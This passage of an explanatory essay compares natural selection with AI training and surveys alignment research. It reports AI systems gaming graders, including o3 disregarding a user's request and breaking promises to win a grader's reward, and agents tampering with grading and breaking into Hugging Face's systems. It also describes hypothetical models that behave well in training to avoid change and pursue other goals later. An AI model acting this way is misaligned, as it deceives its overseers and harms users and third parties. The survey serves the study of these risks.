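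Noble and Bourret also warn that removing a gene can have little effect on a trait even when the gene contributes a lot to it. In the heart's pacemaker, blocking the protein from one gene makes a difference of only 10 to 15 per cent because other proteins compensate, although that protein can supply up to 85 per cent of the current behind the rhythm. In yeast, 80 per cent of about 6,000 genes could be removed without visible effect while the yeast was well fed, but most of those removals mattered once nutrients ran short. This weakens confident claims about the size of a gene's contribution, whether large or small.

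Noble and Bourret's most direct argument against Dawkins is that DNA can't copy itself. In a test tube, chemical copying makes about one error in every few thousand bases, which would mean nearly a million errors in a human genome. A living cell corrects its copies until only about one base in 10 billion is wrong, or less than one error per genome. They conclude that the replicator can't be separate from its vehicle. But Dawkins's distinction requires that differences in a gene's sequence persist in its copies, whether or not the gene does the copying itself. The cell's accurate copying ensures that they persist.

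Noble and Bourret have a stronger argument when they point out that a child inherits more than DNA. Researchers removed the nucleus from a goldfish egg and replaced it with the nucleus of a carp cell. According to Noble and Bourret, the resulting fish had a number of vertebrae about halfway between the two species. So the genes in the nucleus don't build the fish alone. A gene-centred biologist can reply that a goldfish's genes helped to make the egg, but those genes belonged to a different animal from the one that grew from it.

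Much of the dispute arises because the two sides ask different questions. Noble wants to know what makes a heart beat or an athlete train, so it makes sense for him to start without assuming that one level matters most. Gene-centred biologists want to know which inherited differences have accumulated over thousands of generations, and they can be right about that without explaining why one twin took up running.

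### Emergent goals that serve the genes

A goal can belong to a whole organism and still serve every gene in it. When a new virus infects a person, certain immune cells mutate a small part of their antibody genes about a million times faster than normal. Cells whose antibodies happen to fit the virus multiply, and the others die. None of the person's inherited genes specifies the antibody that works, because no ancestor had met this virus. Noble and Noble (2017), in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, describe the process as goal-directed because the system as a whole detects the threat, varies only what needs to vary and keeps what succeeds. They accept that natural selection produced this mechanism. If it works, the person recovers, which benefits all of their genes.

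Even organisms that follow very simple rules can depart from the genes' as-if goal. Plankton, for example, may swim into danger when they follow a researcher's lamp instead of daylight.

Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, recommends using integrated information to measure how far a whole exceeds its parts. Integrated information is roughly the information in a system's causal connections beyond what its parts contain separately. Researchers calculated it for a simulation of 277 of the roundworm's neurons and found it was above zero under a wide range of conditions. By this measure, the worm's nervous system is more than the sum of its parts, but the result gives no reason to think the worm is working against its genes.

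Farnsworth's other proposal, counting the levels of control an organism has over its own targets, better captures the difference between worms and people. A bacterium regulates itself by inherited targets, which counts as one level. An organism that sets itself a target to serve a higher goal has at least two, and Farnsworth thinks more levels require memory and a model of oneself. A woman who decides to run a marathon, and therefore to get up at six, has several. At each added level, experience can influence what she does. But she could use the same levels of control to plan a large family, so we can't tell from their number whom her plans will benefit.

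The idea that a person's goals might be the sum of the genes' goals can also be taken literally. When a man gives up having a child to help an unrelated friend and gets nothing in return, the sacrifice is a loss for every one of his genes, so the total is a loss however we weight them. If his goals were a weighted sum of what benefits his genes, he would never make the sacrifice. Dawkins did not think human goals were such a sum. When Midgley read him as saying that human emotions are exclusively self-interested, he replied in *In defence of selfish genes* that his central point had no connection with this.

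But a craving for tobacco fails the same test. It can lead a man to harm the prospects of all his genes, and nobody would call it a higher goal for that reason. Failing the test shows only that a motive doesn't track what is good for the genes, and a proxy that misfires in new conditions can explain that.

Emergence helps to explain which goals people can have. Someone can give a kidney to a stranger only if she has combined ideas about surgery, risk and other people's suffering, and no gene or single neuron contains that combination. Natural selection never acted on how brains like hers respond to those ideas, and much of her brain's wiring depended on experience. Her goal is therefore emergent in the weak sense. It also differs from her genes' as-if goal, but for a separate reason, which is that the operation doesn't help her or her relatives have more children.

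A couple who save for five years to pay for fertility treatment have an equally emergent goal. It depends on what they know about medicine and money, their promises to each other, and the child they imagine having. If the treatment works, it will also spread their genes.

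## What AI alignment researchers infer from the human case

The couple saving for fertility treatment and the man who gives a kidney to a stranger share the same evolutionary history. Selection favoured one kind of outcome, the spread of genes, but it produced people who want very different things, some of which do nothing for their genes. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, see this as a warning about the systems engineers are now building.

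### The argument in four steps

A language model is a large neural network that produces text. Engineers don't write its aims into it line by line. In the later part of training, a person or a program grades its responses, and software adjusts the network's connections so that highly graded responses become more likely. Nobody directly chooses which aims, if any, develop inside the network along the way. The argument from evolution runs as follows:

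1. Natural selection favoured genes for one effect, which was spreading copies of themselves.
2. It produced people who want other things, and who go on wanting them after they learn what selection favoured.
3. Training resembles selection, because it keeps whatever internal changes raise a score, whatever aims come with them.
4. So an AI that engineers train for one goal may end up with another.

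The first step is true only in the as-if sense, and genes in one body don't always benefit from the same outcome. The second step has good support from contraception, small families and people's pursuit of other goals for their own sake. Most of the dispute is about the third step, and about some writers' further claim that the difference in goals would be disastrous once the AI was powerful enough.

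### From a technical paper to a popular book

Evan Hubinger and four colleagues gave the argument its standard technical form in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They used the term mesa-optimiser for a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Its goal can differ from the one that training scores, just as a person's goals can differ from what selection favoured. They worried most about a kind of network that nobody had yet built, which would understand its situation well enough to behave as its developers wanted during training, so that they wouldn't change it, and would pursue its own goal afterwards.

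In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, used the human case to explain why he expected an AI's fast-growing abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour would. Apes eat because they are hungry and can't reason about fitness. Humans eventually could, but they didn't start eating or having sex to increase their fitness. "Instead, they invent condoms," Soares wrote, in a passage that Jacob Cannell (2023) quotes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Soares argued that bad reasoning is corrected by its results wherever someone relies on it, but that nothing outside training corrects a goal. He called the point at which an AI's abilities carry over and its good behaviour does not the "sharp left turn".

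Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, presented the argument to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is artificial sweetener. Someone who watched our ancestors looking for energy-rich food would hardly have predicted that their descendants would make a sweet powder with no energy in it. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a powerful AI's preferences would be connected to its training in a similarly indirect way, and that its makers couldn't foresee them. The sweetener illustrates unpredictability well, but it is much weaker support for the book's title, which also depends on claims about what such an AI could do and how little room its preferences would leave for people.

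Soares has asked people to keep these claims separate. He hopes nobody will dispute that humans are not trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, but he thinks it is more debatable whether the future would go badly if an AI cared about human good only as much as people care about their fitness.

### Whether eight billion people count as a success

Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks the human case shows the opposite of what Soares concludes. If we measure evolution's success by the number of copies of a species' genes, humans outscore a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. If intelligence tended to stop behaviour from serving reproduction, we might also expect to find ruins left by intelligent species that lost interest in breeding and died out, but nobody has found any. Cannell thinks it doesn't matter that few people think about reproductive fitness,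 because a design should be judged by its results.

Readers of Cannell's essay replied that selection favours alleles that become more common relative to their rivals, even if this shrinks the population. For example, an allele could always give carriers 10 per cent more children than non-carriers but reduce everyone's fertility as it spreads. If the number of children per non-carrier couple falls steadily from 2.4 when nobody has the allele to 1.2 as it spreads to everyone, the allele still takes over, and the average couple ends up with 1.32 children. Cannell answered that populations with such alleles tend to disappear, so selection between populations counts too. It does, but it is usually much weaker than selection within them. Measured by how common their genes become relative to rival genes, most people in rich countries achieve much less than they could.

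Soares himself replies by considering what people would do with more power. Human numbers grew while people still needed bodies and children to get most of what they wanted. He asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children replaced their DNA with silicon. If parents would still love them, a civilisation of people who got everything they wanted might contain no genes. One reader objected that humans might instead settle the galaxy in their present bodies, and so spread their genes further than any other animal has. Neither future has happened, so human history can't resolve the disagreement.

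Someone asked Cannell about a single AI that cared about human welfare no more, on average, than people care about maximising their descendants. He compared it to one medieval person gaining magical power over the whole world. He estimated a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of fitness, and conceded that this left a high risk of disaster.

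His optimism therefore depends on power being spread among many AIs. Imagine 100 equally powerful AIs that each give a tenth of their effort to human welfare and the rest to some goal that no other AI shares. Human welfare then gets 10 per cent of the effort, and no other goal gets more than 0.9 per cent. But AIs that a few companies had trained in similar ways could easily all have the same other goal, which would then get 90 per cent.

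### Whether selection had a target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, objected to the first step in 2023. He argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait in particular conditions, and was never a fixed target that human minds could miss. For example, some bacteria make a toxin along with its antidote. This helps them while their neighbours are vulnerable, but once most of them are resistant, bacteria that save energy by not making the toxin do better, so selection favours opposite traits at different times. By contrast, AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, was rewarded throughout its training for winning. An AI trained on one explicit goal throughout might therefore adopt that goal more reliably than people adopted any goal.

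*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical example to show how much the favoured behaviour depends on conditions. Copies of an AI agent can either finish a task or obey a rule of conduct. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and obeying the rule in the rest. All copies in a generation face the same conditions, and those that make the wrong choice leave no copies. If every copy always finishes the task, each has the best possible chance of success, but the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage that grows fastest has 80 per cent of its copies finishing the task and 20 per cent obeying the rule. If each successful copy leaves two copies, this lineage grows by about 21 per cent per generation in the long run, while one that splits evenly doesn't grow at all. In a test environment that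 rewards only the task, the lineage that always finishes it would grow fastest.

One of Sotala's critics accepted most of his biology but replied that the argument doesn't need a fixed target, only abstract drives, such as curiosity or compassion, that lead to very different actions when the world changes. For most of history, nobody could have set out to eradicate a disease. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people with the same drives as their ancestors wiped out smallpox.

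Sotala replied that those ancestors would have understood why anyone would want to, since they hated disease too, and might have approved. He accepts that an AI's behaviour may shift by some unknown amount in new conditions, but rejects the stronger claim that human history shows it will shift catastrophically by default.

Much of this disagreement is about which standard to apply. People who lived a thousand years ago would recognize the end of smallpox as a success by their own values. Contraception is a failure if the standard is spreading genes, even if the desires behind it are familiar. A developer is in the ancestors' position if training gives the AI roughly the right motives, and in something like the genes' position if training gives it only motives that happened to score well. Sotala's examples show that motives can survive a great change in circumstances, but this helps the developer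 only if the AI had the right motives to begin with.

### A lifetime of learning as the comparison

Quintin Pope, one of the two main proponents of shard theory, thinks the argument is wrong to compare AI training with evolution. Evolution set up the brain's rewards and ways of learning, but a person acquires most knowledge and many goals within one lifetime. Training an AI adjusts the connections that produce its behaviour, as a lifetime of learning does. Learning and selection also operate on very different scales. A thirty-year-old's brain has been learning for almost a billion seconds, while selection has acted on that person's genes only through how many offspring they and their relatives have had.

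Pope argues that a modern person who loves ice cream grew up with it, found it rewarding and learned to want more. Her reward system worked as usual, so she isn't an ancestral human whose training has failed in a new environment. Pope also attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture, which let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned. Since AI developers already pass on what their systems learn, he sees no reason to expect the same kind of leap in AI.

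Pope's comparison of AI training to lifetime learning predicts how an AI acquires its goals better than a comparison to evolution does. If Turner is right, genes can't attach a reward directly to an abstract idea such as honesty, whereas a developer can reward an honest answer whenever a grader recognises one. But the goals people learn during their lives still differ from the rewards that shaped them. A man whose daughter's laughter has rewarded him for years wants her to be happy, and would refuse a drug that gave him the same pleasure while she suffered. If AI training works the same way, a model would come to value things that accompanied its rewards. Whether those were the things its developers intended would depend on how well the grading picked them out.

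### Copying the way genes align brains

Geoffrey Miller, who used evidence on heritability to criticise shard theory, treats the relation between genes and brains as an alignment problem that nature has partly solved. Genes are slow and perceive nothing, much as people might seem to a superintelligent AI. Yet for more than 500 million years, genes have built brains whose behaviour mostly helps those genes spread. Miller thinks engineers should study how genes do this.

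He describes a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Each creature in it had one network that chose actions and another that evaluated how well the creature was doing. Genes determined the evaluation network, and the action network learned from its evaluations. In the first generations these evaluations were poor, so the creatures got steadily better at harmful behaviour, such as running towards predators. After many generations of deaths, the survivors' evaluations were good enough to learn from.

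Miller distrusts attempts to align an AI with one clever reward, because real animals have many separate motives, such as those for food, safety and mates, with no master goal that weighs them all. He also suspects that if a brain had a single general measure of fitness, other animals could too easily manipulate it, and its owner could too easily satisfy the measure by a shortcut.

But he also concludes that engineers can borrow the idea of many specialised rewards without being able to find the right ones as evolution did, if a single failure might be catastrophic. Evolution produced these motives through the deaths of vast numbers of animals, and nearly all species have gone extinct. The animals whose behaviour best serves their genes also tend to have few ways around their proxies. Humans have found the most, and an advanced AI would be more like a human than a honeybee in that respect.

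### Where the two cases differ

| | Natural selection and human brains | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | Genes that influence how a brain grows and learns | The network's own connections |
| How often feedback comes | About once a generation, through numbers of offspring | After every batch of graded responses |
| Inspection and correction | None | Developers can test the model, examine its workings, change the grading and train it again |
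| Understanding of the target | No ancestor had the concept of inclusive fitness | Some models can describe their graders and guess what earns a high score |

The first two differences should give a developer finer control than selection exerted, but the value of inspection depends on how good the tests are. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modelled populations of AI systems whose "beliefs" each have a test score and a true value, with selection acting only on the score. Even if the two correlate at 0.8, about 10 per cent of randomly drawn beliefs score well but do harm. In one version, a tenth of the initial beliefs belonged to a harmful cluster that scored as well as the good ones. By the end, harmful beliefs that scored well made up about 32 per cent of all beliefs. Deception fell significantly only when evaluators improved and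 kept updating their questions while the systems kept varying. Natural selection has no evaluator who could do this, so developers have an advantage if they improve and update their tests.

The last difference is the hardest to assess. A model that has learned about AI training from its data can represent its grader while it is still being trained, so it might acquire exactly the goal that training selects for.

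### What trained models aim at

Some AI systems have acquired proxies much as people did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game and learned to run to the right instead. The program had no concept of a grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this kind of system from a reward-seeker, which works out what would earn a high score and acts accordingly. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly. For example, it might decide against cheating on a test because it expects the grader to notice.

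For that reason, good behaviour can't show whether a model is doing what its developers intend or what it expects the grader to reward. Højmark's team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous tendencies, found a way to distinguish the two. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents were meant to avoid showing how AI models behave, so that the copies couldn't imitate them. The researchers could then compare the copies' code to see whether each leaned towards the style its grader preferred or the style its users preferred.

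The grader's and users' preferences had to conflict, because in earlier trials with only one party's preferences, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same. The team also checked the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

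The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking its promise. In the documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other preferred finishing the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents had the grader rewarding completion | Broke its promise when the documents had the grader rewarding honesty |
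|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Reversing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run across 14 sets of coding tasks, though by varying amounts. Choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, became more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences after training that taught it to cheat.

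These results come mostly from coding tasks, where training rewards are especially clear, and the versions of o3 tested were unfinished. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers, and it isn't yet clear what made o3 different.

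Variety in training may be part of the reason a general strategy wins out over simple habits. Suppose that each round of training doubles the weight of whatever earned a high grade in that round, and that "work out what the grader wants" starts with a thousandth of the weight of a simple habit that suits one task. After 20 rounds on that task, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit still has a thousand times the weight. If the 20 rounds use 20 different tasks, each with its own habit, each habit doubles once while the general strategy doubles 20 times and ends up with more than 500 times the weight of any habit.

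*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller toy model, in which reward-seeking, however rare at first, prevails if there is enough variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. Most arguments about how traits spread have been qualitative so far, and researchers could use these measurements to test them.

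*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three kinds of motivation that could all do equally well in training. A model might want reward or something close to it, such as being the version developers deploy. It might want something else and seek reward as a means to it. Or it might have a patchwork of motives, as humans do, that together produce behaviour that scores highly. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that models will want reward or deployment, but such goals are simple and apply in every situation, which may give them an advantage.

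### Two gaps instead of one

An AI that seeks reward doesn't fit the second step of the argument from evolution, because it has adopted the as-if goal of its training, like the fertility doctor who set out to spread his genes. The danger comes instead from the difference between what the grader rewards and what the developers wanted. The human case has no such difference, because there are no intentions behind natural selection that fitness could fail to capture.

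This gap can have serious consequences. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 that gave about 1,200 AI agents a cybersecurity task each. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators found that the agents spent much of their activity trying to understand, fool or tamper with the grading system. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded hacking into Hugging Face, so the agents must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score. That is plausible, but Brennan and colleagues caution that the observations don't establish how the agents came to behave this way.

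Heylighen doubts that language models have goals of their own. Evolution gave organisms drives to keep themselves alive, whereas a language model takes its goals from a user's prompt. He is right that nothing in a model's history resembles hunger. But in one exchange that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, and data supplied with the request showed that a grader would reward even ones. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce aims that conflict with the prompt, even in a system with no body to maintain.

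Evidence also suggests that good traits can spread. OpenAI added a small amount of training in honesty, fairness, openness to correction and similar traits to a model's ordinary training. The model became more truthful and open to correction across a range of behaviours. This counts against the idea that good behaviour always stays tied to the situations in which training rewarded it. However, a reward-seeker might show the same improvement if it had learned that graders like honesty.

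### How much weight the human case still carries

Evolution was once the main example of a process that selects for one thing and produces minds that want another. The coin-collecting program shows that training can do this too, so the fourth step of the argument no longer depends on the analogy with evolution.

The human case still shows a highly intelligent learner finding out what selection had favoured and not adopting it as a goal, which no experiment on a simple program can show. Soares's "sharp left turn" relies heavily on that. But it is a single example, and human motives took shape long before humans could understand the target. A model that learns about its grader during training is in a different position, and late versions of o3 seem to have moved towards the target. The human case therefore deserves little weight as a forecast of which goals an AI will have or how far they will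 stray, but more as a reason not to infer a mind's goals from the fact that it has so far produced what selection favoured.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), judged most language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future models. Direct tests are a better guide to those models than human history is. Researchers could give two copies of OpenAI's more honest model opposite documents about whether its grader rewards honesty. If both copies stayed equally honest, that would be good evidence that the model's honesty didn't depend on the grader's approval.
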